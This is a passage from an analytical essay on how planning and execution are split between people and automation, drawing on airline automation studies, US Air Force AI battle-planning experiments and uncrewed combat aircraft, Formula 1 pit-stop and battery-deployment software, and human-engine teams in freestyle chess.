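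This fits Bainbridge's account closely. The automation handed over control without warning, at night, when the instruments were unreliable, to people who had to work out what was happening before they could choose what to do. But the BEA also found that the copilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have had the skill to lose through disuse. Automation may still have contributed, since an airline that relies on the autopilot at high altitude has less reason to teach pilots to fly by hand there. One accident is not enough evidence to separate the effects of disuse from those of poor training.

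#### Sixteen airline pilots in a simulator

Casner and colleagues tried to measure the effects directly. They asked sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, to fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, in a simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded errors large enough to matter in real operations, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

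In one set of flights, the pilots had no autopilot or flight director, so they had to read the instruments and move the controls themselves, but the computer still gave them the route. In another, they navigated without the computer, using older equipment that picks up radio beacons. They had to keep track of their position, read the charts and decide what came next.

| Task | Attempts with a significant error |
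|---|---|
| **Flying by hand during arrival** | |
| Keeping to the course | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping to the altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Keeping to the speed | 7 of 48 |
| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

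The pilots flew by hand fairly well, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the automation off. With the autopilot on, they made one altitude error and four speed errors in the same number of attempts. They did much worse at navigation. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and only one of the sixteen made none of the navigation errors. Nearly all of them could still operate the old equipment, but they had trouble following the plan and working out the next step. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

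The researchers also introduced faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. One was a blocked airspeed system, similar to the fault on Air France 447. All the pilots remarked that something was wrong, and fifteen eventually diagnosed the fault. But fifteen also let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others set it off four to thirteen times.

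About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 per cent when flying entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Some pilots seem to have used the time freed by automation to think about other things, although it is supposed to let them follow the flight as a whole.

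The study had only sixteen volunteers and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows poor performance more clearly than it shows a loss of skill. Navigation may be harder than holding an altitude. The link between weak navigation and wandering thoughts is a correlation, and something else may cause both. But in a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their model, Mengelkoch and two colleagues did measure loss. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

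Manual skills survive disuse better than thinking skills, which is a problem for anyone who wants people to keep the thinking and give up the manual work. Airline pilots still decide whether to go round a storm, so they still practise choosing plans and do not necessarily become bad at it. The thinking skills that faded were the ones the computer had taken over. People seem to keep the parts of planning that they still do, but if the automation fails they need the other parts as well.

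### Replies from training and design

The most direct remedy is to make people practise. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. Casner and colleagues recommended more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and noted good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills.

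What pilots practise matters. Seven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, yet they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had argued that training should teach general problem-solving strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Such training costs money, and the most reliable systems may need the most of it, because their operators encounter the fewest problems day to day.

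A second remedy is to have pilots monitor more actively, for example by always making the rough calculations that airlines ask for. Casner and colleagues recommended this too, but doubted whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

Designers can also make automation easier to supervise. An automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted such systems to fail obviously and to warn of unusual trends. Air France 447 shows that this is not enough, because the autopilot's disconnection was obvious but the crew still had to work out what the aircraft was doing.

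Bainbridge's most demanding proposal was that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow. This works for a route change, since the crew can spend a minute comparing fuel figures, but in a dogfight it would lose the speed that was DARPA's reason for using software. The proposal therefore suits the top of ACE's hierarchy far better than the bottom. A pilot commanding four uncrewed aircraft could not take over flying them all. The useful interventions would be to call off an attack or change its target, and those depend more on knowing what the aircraft can do than on skill with the controls.

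There is also some evidence that automation helps people plan. Bainbridge described a 1981 study in which pilots reported that under autopilot they planned in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things, which is the benefit Kasparov hoped for in chess. However, the study relied on the pilots' own accounts of their planning.

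### Software moves up the hierarchy

The skills objection assumes that people still do the planning. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that also does some of the planning, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from private companies, get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job. Battle managers are officers or enlisted specialists who direct forces during an operation. They then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. For the first experiment, in summer 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no increase in mistakes.

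#### Choosing weapons

DASH 2 covered choosing the best available weapon for a target, the lowest of the decisions that ACE leaves to a human. Major General Robert Claude gave the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. But not all of the software's plans would have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

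In the Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, since the human plans may also have been flawed. Henley adds that a single adjustment to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

Claude concluded that for the foreseeable future a human would have to check that the plans were viable and make the decision. This seems hard to do at full speed. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, for about twenty problems. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly seventeen hours to check one company's output, and ten seconds is not long enough to find a subtle error. In practice the person would look at a few plans that the software ranked highest,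 so the ranking would largely determine which plan was chosen.

#### Drawing up the plan

DASH 3, in September 2025, dealt with a higher level of decision. Software from six companies and an Air Force team generated "courses of action", each a sequence of moves with the refuelling, intelligence and other support it needed. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. People and software both received a statement of the commander's aim. In the terms used here, the commander supplied the goal and the software proposed strategies.

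Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while the software took less than a minute. Evaluators judged 48 per cent of the staff's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best software tool.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about twenty pages of briefing material,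 parts of which the people forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reworked the whole package so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of thirteen steps towards an executable plan.

The comparison also matches the best of several tools with typical human performance. The best human team may have scored well above 48 per cent, and the average tool may have scored below 97. The simulation included weather only when organisers announced its effects by hand, which matters because weather had caused problems for the software in DASH 2. A fairer contest would give experienced planners familiar problems and compare every tool with every team. Still, planners in a real war may also be tired, rushed and facing unfamiliar problems, so the conditions were not simply unfair to them.

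One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave the staff a starting point. That suggests a division in which the machine drafts the strategy and a person improves it, unlike the division in ACE. DASH 3's headline figures compare people with software, so they do not show how much people improved the software's plans.

#### Linking the steps

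In May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force linked several such tools in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended ways to deal with a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing so, and a third added the support needed for a complete course of action. These functions cover much of the upper part of ACE's hierarchy. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

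Ohlund compared the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general, and described the aim as presenting "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander" (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is level two or three on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer works out options and a person decides. The software that flew the X-62A made far smaller decisions but carried them out itself. So the Air Force is letting software work on larger decisions while giving it less authority over them. The software still has influence, since a commander cannot choose a plan that it has left out.

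A further DASH in July 2026 turned to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments now give people ambiguous problems where they must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". As software takes over the more routine planning, the Air Force is preparing its people for these harder judgements.

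#### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will fly with the US Air Force's crewed fighters, are now going into production. Two designs, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, won production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By the end of July, Anduril's first Ohio-built jet had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own (Ryan 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the Air Force now plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032. On 2 December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics design had fired an air-to-air missile from its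 internal weapons bay in a test.

These milestones concern the machine's half of the work, since a jet can fire a missile whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The software contracts are more relevant to who plans. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reported that the Air Force awarded them separately from the aircraft contracts, and Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counted six companies selected to supply software for carrying out missions. If the Air Force can change the software without changing the jet, it can also change how much the pilot decides. A pilot who chooses the targets one year might only approve them the next, in the same aircraft. The Air Force would also have to change its rules and retrain its crews. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, similarly wrote in September that the service will need new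 doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents.

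## How motorsport divides race strategy from driving

A Formula 1 driver's role is nearly the opposite of that of a pilot commanding uncrewed aircraft. The driver steers, brakes and overtakes, while other people, helped by software, decide the strategy for the whole race. To the driver, this looks like the reverse of Kasparov's division, but it looks less so to the team's strategists, who sit at a trackside post called the pit wall.

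### Who decides what

Race strategy is mostly about tyres, which get slower as they wear. Each race offers three compounds. Soft tyres are fast at first but wear quickly, hard tyres are slower but last longer, and medium tyres fall in between. In a dry race every driver must use at least two compounds, so everyone has to stop at least once, losing roughly 20 to 30 seconds. The strategists decide how many stops to make, on which laps and for which tyres. These decisions count as strategy in the sense used here because they concern order and resources.

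In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025), Thomas, Russo and colleagues from Imperial College London and the Mercedes team describe the usual procedure. Strategists first list candidate plans, trying to allow for events such as a safety car, which leads the field round slowly after an accident. They then run millions of simulated races, varying the chance events, to see how well each plan does. During the race, they decide whether to keep to the plan. An engineer radios the decision to the driver, who carries it out or objects, perhaps because the tyres feel better than the data suggest.

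Planning on the pit wall works much like Advanced Chess. People propose a few plans, use software to see where each is likely to lead, and choose one. The roles are reversed in execution, where the driver, who did not make the plan, carries it out instead of a machine. The planning roles would be reversed too if software proposed the plan and people merely accepted it.

A person drives the car because the rules require it. Autosport quotes the sporting regulations: "The driver must drive the F1 car alone and unaided." This rule applies to driving, so it does not stop a team from using software to plan its pit stops.

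We therefore can't use Formula 1 to judge whether people drive better than machines. In 2022 Peter Wurman and colleagues published results for Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that drives cars in the video game Gran Turismo. It outperformed the world's top players and used several ways of overtaking in corners, as Thomas and colleagues note. The races were simulated, like the AlphaDogfight Trials, so they don't show that the program would win on a real track. Even if it would, Formula 1 could keep its human drivers, because spectators may care about who is driving as well as how fast the cars go.

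### When a second stop pays

Suppose a race lasts 50 laps and each lap on a set of tyres is 0.1 seconds slower than the one before. A driver who stops once, halfway, runs two stints of 25 laps. Each stint loses 0.1 × (0 + 1 + ... + 24) = 30 seconds compared with running every lap on new tyres, or 60 in all. A driver who stops twice can run stints of 17, 17 and 16 laps, which lose 13.6, 13.6 and 12 seconds, or 39.2 in all.

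The second stop therefore saves 20.8 seconds that would have been lost to wear. It is worth making only if stopping adds less time than that.

In *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, Méndez and Thraves (2026) estimated the time lost to a pit stop at eight circuits. In clear running, it ranged from 18.8 seconds in Belgium to 29.9 in Singapore. With the imaginary tyres above, one stop would be better at five of the circuits and two stops at the other three. Behind a safety car, or under a virtual safety car (a speed limit for the whole field), a stop lost only 11.5 to 17.7 seconds because the other cars were also going slowly. If the safety car came at the right moment, a second stop would be worthwhile at all eight circuits.

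A safety car can therefore overturn a plan within a lap. Suppose a stop costs 24 seconds in clear running and 16 behind a safety car, roughly the figures for Bahrain. Before the race, one stop is the better plan, with a total loss of 84 seconds against 87.2 for two. Then a safety car comes out as the driver finishes lap 17, before making any stop. The main options are now:

| Choice | Tyre wear | Time lost in stops | Total |
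|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and stop on lap 25 | 60.0 s | 24 s | 84.0 s |
| Stop now and run to the end | 66.4 s | 16 s | 82.4 s |
| Stop now and again on lap 34 | 39.2 s | 40 s | 79.2 s |

The two-stop plan was 3.2 seconds slower than the original plan before the race but is now 4.8 seconds faster. The strategists have to work this out quickly. In the dry races of 2021 to 2024, about two thirds of the stops under a safety car came on its first lap.

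The example leaves out other cars, which can spoil a plan that would be faster on an empty track. A driver who rejoins behind a slower car after a pit stop may get stuck there. Méndez and Thraves estimated the chance of overtaking when a driver's pace should bring them exactly level with the car ahead by the end of the lap. It was 34 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in Singapore.

It also leaves out the gamble on whether a safety car will appear. Past races suggested a 93 per cent chance of at least one in Singapore, which is a good reason to delay a stop there and hope to lose less time by stopping behind one, but none appeared in 2024.

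Even so, much of this strategy is arithmetic. Once someone knows how fast the tyres wear and how much time a stop adds, they can calculate how many stops to make. Judgement is needed mainly when the inputs are uncertain, such as when it might rain or a rival might respond. Pit stops are therefore a promising area for software that makes the decisions itself.

### Software that chooses the stops

Thomas and colleagues thought the usual procedure was slow and laborious, and that plans fixed before the race could not adapt to what happened in it. They built a program called RSRL that decides on every lap whether the car should stay out or stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. It bases each decision on facts such as the gaps to nearby cars, the state of the tyres and whether a safety car is out.

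RSRL learned through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed. Most of the reward came at the end of the race and equalled 100 times the championship points for the finishing position, so a win earned 2,500. The program also gained 1 for an ordinary lap and lost 1,000 for breaking the tyre rules. The researchers did not reward promising plans during the race, because nobody can tell halfway through whether a stop was right.

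Researchers tested RSRL in Mercedes' race simulator on the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix, using a car whose speed would normally put it between fifth and sixth. Over 1,920 simulated races, the car's average finishing position with RSRL was 5.33, compared with 5.63 when plans were chosen at random from those published on the Formula 1 website and 5.86 with Mercedes' existing strategy software. The gains are small partly because no strategy can make a car of that speed win regularly.

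The Bahrain result makes the new program look better than it is, though. The researchers also trained a version on nine tracks and tested it on fourteen. Its average finishing position was 5.88, against 5.39 for Mercedes' software, which did better on ten of the fourteen. Oddly, the new version did slightly better on average than Mercedes' software on the five tracks it had never seen, and worse on the nine it had trained on.

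A version trained only on the Japanese track beat Mercedes' software there by 1.77 places but failed badly elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi it typically didn't stop until about lap 38, then stopped again on laps 41 and 42. A human strategist new to the track would be unlikely to make that mistake. The program had learned a plan that worked in Japan but little about pit stops in general.

No human strategists took part, so the study compares programs with each other but can't show whether any of them plans better than people. The programs were also trained and tested in the same simulator. If it makes overtaking too easy, a program can learn to rely on passes that would fail in a real race and still score well.

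#### Can a strategist understand the program?

A strategist who must approve a stop needs some way to judge it, so Thomas and colleagues added explanations. One type lists the smallest changes that would have led to a different decision. When RSRL stayed out on lap 10 in Bahrain, the explanation was that it would have stopped for soft tyres if about four and a half more laps had gone by. That would have been around lap 14, when Max Verstappen, who won the actual race, stopped for soft tyres.

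Those explanations come from a decision tree, a simpler model that imitates RSRL through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a test on 100 simulated races, the tree matched RSRL's decision 92.6 per cent of the time. A tree that always predicted "stay out" would have scored 93.3 per cent, because RSRL stays out on most laps. RSRL made 342 stops, and the tree predicted the right stop on the right lap for only 45. It may have missed some of the others by only a lap. Still, the explanations were least reliable for stops, which are the decisions a strategist most needs to check.

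#### Replaying the 2024 season

Méndez and Thraves, of the University of Chile, came closer to comparing programs with people. They built a simulator from public data on races since 2021 and trained programs to choose pit stops in it, using only information available before each race. They then replayed eight races from 2024, each time in the place of one driver who had started between sixth and thirteenth. The rivals' pit stops and the safety cars matched the real race, while lap times and overtaking varied by chance.

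Researchers simulated each race 500 times with a program choosing the pit stops, and compared the results with simulations of the driver's actual stops. With the best program, the driver finished an average of 0.66 places higher. In Belgium, however, the actual strategy beat all the programs.

Two thirds of a place is a useful gain. Even half a place per race adds up to twelve places over a 24-race season. Alpine finished sixth in the 2024 teams' championship, only seven points ahead of Haas. In 2023, sixth place earned an estimated $8 million more in prize money than seventh.

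But the measurement is not very reliable. With their actual stops, the drivers finished an average of 0.94 places higher in the simulator than in reality, an error larger than the gain. Comparing both strategies inside the simulator removes some of this error, but only if the error affects both equally. The simulated rivals also stopped on the same laps whatever the program did, whereas a real team might have responded to an early stop by stopping early too.

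The real strategists may also have had good reasons that the simulator leaves out, such as a weather forecast, a mechanical problem or an instruction from the head of the team, so part of the 0.66 may reflect missing information rather than poor planning. A better test would give a program and a team's strategists the same live data during a race, record what each would do, and compare the predictions with what then happened.

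The study also tested a conventional optimiser, which recalculates the fastest sequence of stops every lap as though the driver were alone on the track. It finished roughly 0.2 places ahead of the actual strategies. The learning program gained more, and most of its gain presumably came from allowing for traffic and future safety cars. People often regard handling such uncertainty as a matter for human judgement.

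### A display for the strategist

Méndez and Thraves do not propose to replace strategists. They turned their program into a display that shows the likely results of each choice, which works as follows:

1. The strategist picks a lap, and the computer takes the state of the race at that point.
2. For each of the four actions, it simulates the rest of the race 500 times. The program makes all the later pit-stop decisions.
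3. The display shows the spread of finishing positions and the average championship points for each action.

In an example based on the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, the program makes the decisions for Lando Norris's car. On lap 7 the car is sixth on soft tyres when a safety car comes out. Stopping for medium tyres gives the best results, averaging a finishing position of 4.18 and 12.13 points. Switching to hard tyres earns about half a point less, and staying out or fitting another set of soft tyres earns about two points less.

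A bare recommendation to fit medium tyres would not show how these alternatives differ. The display shows that a strategist with some reason to prefer hard tyres would lose little by choosing them, but would need a very good reason to stay out. The calculation takes about 13 seconds on eight parallel processes, and a lap there takes more than a minute and a half, so a team could use the display during a race.

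In the real race, Norris started on medium tyres and stayed out behind the safety car. A version of the program that takes this into account would have had him stop for soft tyres, gaining an estimated 2.9 points.

In a retrospective comparison across all eight races, the program's choices matched the teams' on 94 per cent of laps, mostly because neither called for a stop. They differed on 28 laps, and one choice was clearly better in simulations on twelve of these. The program's choice was better on seven, by an average of 0.73 points, and the team's was better on five, by an average of 0.23, even though the simulations used the program's own simulator. On one lap in Bahrain, the program would have given Fernando Alonso hard tyres and his team kept him out, but medium tyres would have been better than either.

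The display can therefore expose only some of the program's mistakes. Since the program makes all the later decisions in each simulation, an option may look poor only because the program would follow it up badly. Méndez and Thraves have not yet tried the display with working strategists, so nobody knows whether it leads to better decisions. Strategists might accept the top option every time, or override it too often.

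A strategist using this display has a different job from the human partner Kasparov described in 2010. The software proposes the plan and works out its consequences, and the person supplies facts the software lacks. This contribution is useful even if the person is not the better planner, but a team could reduce the need for it by giving the software more data, such as the weather forecast.

### Who controls the battery

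Both studies used races from before 2026, when new rules made battery energy another scarce resource for teams to plan. Until 2025 the combustion engine supplied about 80 per cent of a car's power and the battery the rest. Nichol (2026) explains in *Oscar Piastri makes 'like a passenger' point in F1 AI frustrations* that the split is now close to half and half. Cars recharge largely by braking, and on tracks with few heavy braking zones they cannot recover enough energy to use full power for the whole lap, so a person or a computer has to decide where to use it.

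Software makes most of these decisions. It learns the track over the weekend and works out where on the lap electrical power will save the most time. Waterworth (2026) points out in *F1 drivers fear losing control to ‘AI’ power units* that it does not steer or choose the car's line through a corner. But it keeps adjusting during the lap, so a little wheelspin or a change in throttle can alter how much power is available later.

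Strategists see rationing energy over a lap as a detail of execution, but for the driver it is a large part of the plan for that lap. So in 2026, software has some control over the driver's work as well as influence over the strategists'.

#### The drivers' complaints

The dispute peaked at the Belgian Grand Prix in July. In qualifying, Oscar Piastri of McLaren lost time to his teammate Norris on the track's long straights, without making an obvious mistake in the corners. He objected to "qualifying grids decided by computers behaving or misbehaving". Asked a few days later whether he felt like a passenger of the AI systems, he answered "Sometimes, yes". He said that only about nine hundredths of a second had separated four positions near the front, and that several drivers had lost more than that to things they could not control.

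Drivers have a button that gives extra electrical power. Piastri said it was more for overtaking than for qualifying (RaceXpress, *Kritiek op reglementen bereikt hoogtepunt! Oscar Piastri*, 2026).

Faults in the software are hard to find. Mercedes estimated that its driver George Russell was losing at least two tenths of a second a lap to his teammate because of a deployment problem in one part of the Belgian track. The Race's *How F1 drivers have become hostages to AI in 2026* adds that teams often discover such problems only after a session. Until then, drivers do not know whether their own driving is to blame. Russell said one fault was "deeply embedded in the calibration of the code", in remarks quoted by Grandprix.com's *Piastri a passenger as Wolff admits disadvantage* (2026). This is close to Bainbridge's worry that people cannot supervise automation whose failures they cannot see.

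Piastri's team, McLaren, also has to buy its power units from a rival, Mercedes. McLaren has complained that customers receive less information than Mercedes' own team. Toto Wolff, who heads that team, conceded that it began the new era with an advantage in fitting car and power unit together. Cramton and Stephen, the amateurs who won at freestyle chess, knew their engines from long practice. A driver has far less chance to get to know software that well when another company wrote it and it is still learning on Saturday.

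The clearest conflict over planning came earlier in the season, at the Japanese Grand Prix. Norris was following Lewis Hamilton's Ferrari and planned to wait until after the last chicane, a tight sequence of bends, then use his battery to pass on the straight. Before he got there, the car delivered a surge of power that carried him past Hamilton. "I didn't even want to overtake Lewis," Norris said. The surge left the battery empty for the straight, where Hamilton retook the place.

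According to Hunt (2026) in *F1 Drivers Lose Control*, Norris lifted off the throttle to stay behind, then pressed it again to keep the gap steady. The software may have mistaken the lift for braking at the chicane and switched to the full power planned for the next straight. This account is partly a guess, and Hunt is strongly critical of the rules.

If this is right, the software was carrying out a reasonable plan for a fast lap, but Norris's goal was to finish ahead of Hamilton, which at that moment meant going more slowly. Better calculation would not have helped unless the software also had information about that goal.

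Drivers still have some influence. Autosport explains that the software rewards consistency. A driver who attacks a corner too hard and loses speed has to spend electrical power to regain it, which leaves less for the rest of the lap. Norris agreed that drivers affect deployment but complained that small inputs can have large effects. RacingNews365's *Fernando Alonso seeking complex F1 change after algorithm impact* (2026) reports that Alonso has called for fixes to the algorithms. On this evidence, drivers often cannot predict how their driving will affect the result, which makes it hard for them to plan.

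#### The rule and the governing body's reply

Hunt argues that the software breaks the rule that a driver must drive alone and unaided. Read literally, the rule supports him, because a system that decides when half the car's power arrives is surely an aid. But cars used such algorithms well before 2026, although the algorithms mattered less in those years, and the rule did not keep them out. The governing body, the FIA, seems to tolerate software that manages the power unit, as long as the driver does the steering, braking and accelerating. The surge in Japan shows how hard it is to separate the two, because a car that accelerates more than its driver intended is doing part of the driving.

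Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's head of single-seater racing, called the drivers' comments understandable but rejected a ban. F1VILÁG's *Ezért nem kaphatnak teljes irányítást az F1-es pilóták az energiafelhasználás felett* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. He said that with complete control, drivers would use up their cars' energy leaving the corners, and the cars would slow even more noticeably later on the straights. The rules also limit how much energy a car may use and recover, to stop teams from building ever larger batteries. He did not think people could sensibly manage all those limits while driving.

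His prediction about corner exits seems unlikely to remain a strong objection, because drivers who wasted energy would lose places and would probably learn to spread it out. The point about limits is more persuasive, since keeping within several numerical limits at once, at more than 300 kilometres an hour, is the sort of work that Fitts and colleagues assigned to machines in 1951. But it justifies only letting software enforce the limits. The FIA could still let the driver choose among several deployment plans, including one for following another car closely, and leave the metering to the software. This would apply Kasparov's division inside the cockpit, and it might have kept Norris from passing Hamilton too early.

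Such an arrangement would give drivers more to think about. According to Autosport, Tombazis said before the season that he wanted to avoid making driving "a chess game of energy management", but he also did not want to reduce it to a steering wheel and two pedals. He thought drivers with spare mental capacity should be able to use it to their advantage.

The FIA's main remedy is to make cars depend less on the battery. *‘Step in the right direction’* (Waterworth, 2026) reported in June that drivers broadly welcomed planned changes to the power units for 2027 and 2028. By 2028 the combustion engine should supply 60 per cent of the power and the battery 40. If less of the car's speed depends on the battery, a bad decision about when to use it loses less time, although Hunt finds it bizarre to expect less electrical power to solve a problem caused by its scarcity.

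The improvement may be modest, since Tombazis puts the battery's real share at about 47 per cent now. He expects the change to be "a step better" but not to eliminate the problem. Piastri thinks that manufacturers will improve the software with experience, but that its effects will last as long as these engines do.

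## The case that the division is temporary

In 2010, when Kasparov argued that people should supply the strategy, chess engines calculated well but did not seem to plan. Critics reply that he mistook a stage in machines' development for a lasting difference between machines and people. Aviation gives them some support. Under DARPA's hierarchy, a human chose the weapons, but by 2025 the Air Force was testing software that makes that choice. Chess, however, has the longest record of what happens to the human partner as machines improve.

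### The argument

Erosion is the movement of planning work from people to machines as machines improve. It should continue until people have no planning left to do if four things are true:

1. The boundary between human and machine work marks only what machines cannot yet do well.
2. Machines keep improving, while human ability stays roughly the same.
3. A person helps a team only by changing what the machine would have done, and a better machine leaves fewer changes worth making.
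4. People's own mistakes do not become rarer, so their changes eventually do more harm than good.

A person can avoid doing harm by accepting whatever the machine proposes, but then the team is only as good as the machine. The argument depends only on machines' plans continuing to improve, whether or not machines think as people do.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern holds a strong version of this view. He thinks the period in which people could improve a chess engine's play lasted barely a decade, after which the human partner became "a net liability". He argues that it would have been even shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. He thinks the same period in the board game Go lasted a year at most. The program AlphaGo lost one game to the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after misjudging a position, and a partner as strong as Lee might have caught the error.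 Gwern doubts that anyone could have helped the later version that played Ke Jie in 2017.

Chess ratings support the second claim. Chessdom's *Dramatic fourteenth round of TCEC Stage 2* gives the engine Stockfish a rating of 3133 in April 2014 and its rival Komodo 3131. Estimates for the current Stockfish are around 3700. Engine lists use different scales, so the difference is only approximate, but at face value it means the 2014 Stockfish would score about one point in 28 games against the current one. The highest rating any person has reached is still Magnus Carlsen's 2882, also from 2014.

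People have learned from engines, though. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that players now consider ideas that look far-fetched, because a computer can test them (Wilkenfeld, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*). But human understanding has improved far more slowly than the engines have.

The first claim is the hardest to establish. Machines have taken over many tasks that people once expected to keep, but that does not prove that they could eventually do every kind of planning.

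### Freestyle chess after 2005

The tournament the two New Hampshire amateurs won in 2005 was the first of eight in a series that ran until 2008. Nickel (2014) writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the series favoured centaurs, the players' name for human-machine teams, although engines playing alone drew many games. The centaurs' advantage was larger in events where everyone played everyone, because they could prepare for each opponent in advance.

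Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, measured the quality of moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to judge 850 performances from the freestyle series and almost as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors. Some of those engines had more time per game than the teams, which makes this comparison a little unfair to the teams. Even so, the data give only partial support to the popular claim that centaurs played the most accurate chess of their day.

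#### Cowen's report

The economist Tyler Cowen had helped to popularise that claim in his book *Average Is Over*. In November 2013 he reported that it might be about to stop being true, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). He listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine:

- directing its search towards the more promising lines
- noticing where different engines disagree and making them look again
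- deciding when to spend more time on a move and when to play at once
- preparing an opening trap for an opponent whose habits are known

Cowen expected all of these except the second to become harder as engines improved. Comparing engines could stay useful for longer, but a person would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement and would have more trouble knowing which engine to trust. When engines had obvious faults, an experienced operator knew that one was weak in blocked positions and another strong in endings, but nearly perfect engines give fewer such clues.

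The time available also mattered. Most players on a forum Cowen read thought people still helped when they had a day for each move. Some thought people no longer helped at ninety minutes a game, although the best teams had beaten engines at that speed in about 2008. Cowen warned that the human partner was approaching "zero marginal product", an economist's term for a worker who adds nothing to output. He based this on the opinions of experienced players and said the question needed more systematic testing.

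#### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

The Freestyle Battle, which began three months later, was a fairly good test. Its thirty entrants all played one another, with ninety minutes a game plus fifteen seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played engines 96 times, winning 24 games, drawing 59 and losing 13, which is about 56 per cent of the points. They had played White, and so moved first, more often than the engines, and allowing for that reduces their share to about 54 per cent. This lead is small. If the two sides had been equally strong, the centaurs would have won at least 24 of the 37 decisive games about 5 per cent of the time. A private engine called Cryptic, running on powerful hardware, scored evenly against them, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

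People therefore probably still helped a little at the ninety-minute time control, and the forum's pessimists were slightly premature. The centaurs had White in 20 of their 24 wins against engines, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, the eventual runner-up, prepared for an engine that played automatically. Another entrant had already beaten the engine's French Defence, and Alcala prepared for the same opening because the engine was predictable. Choosing a line because a particular opponent handles it badly is a strategic decision, and such decisions still won games in 2014.

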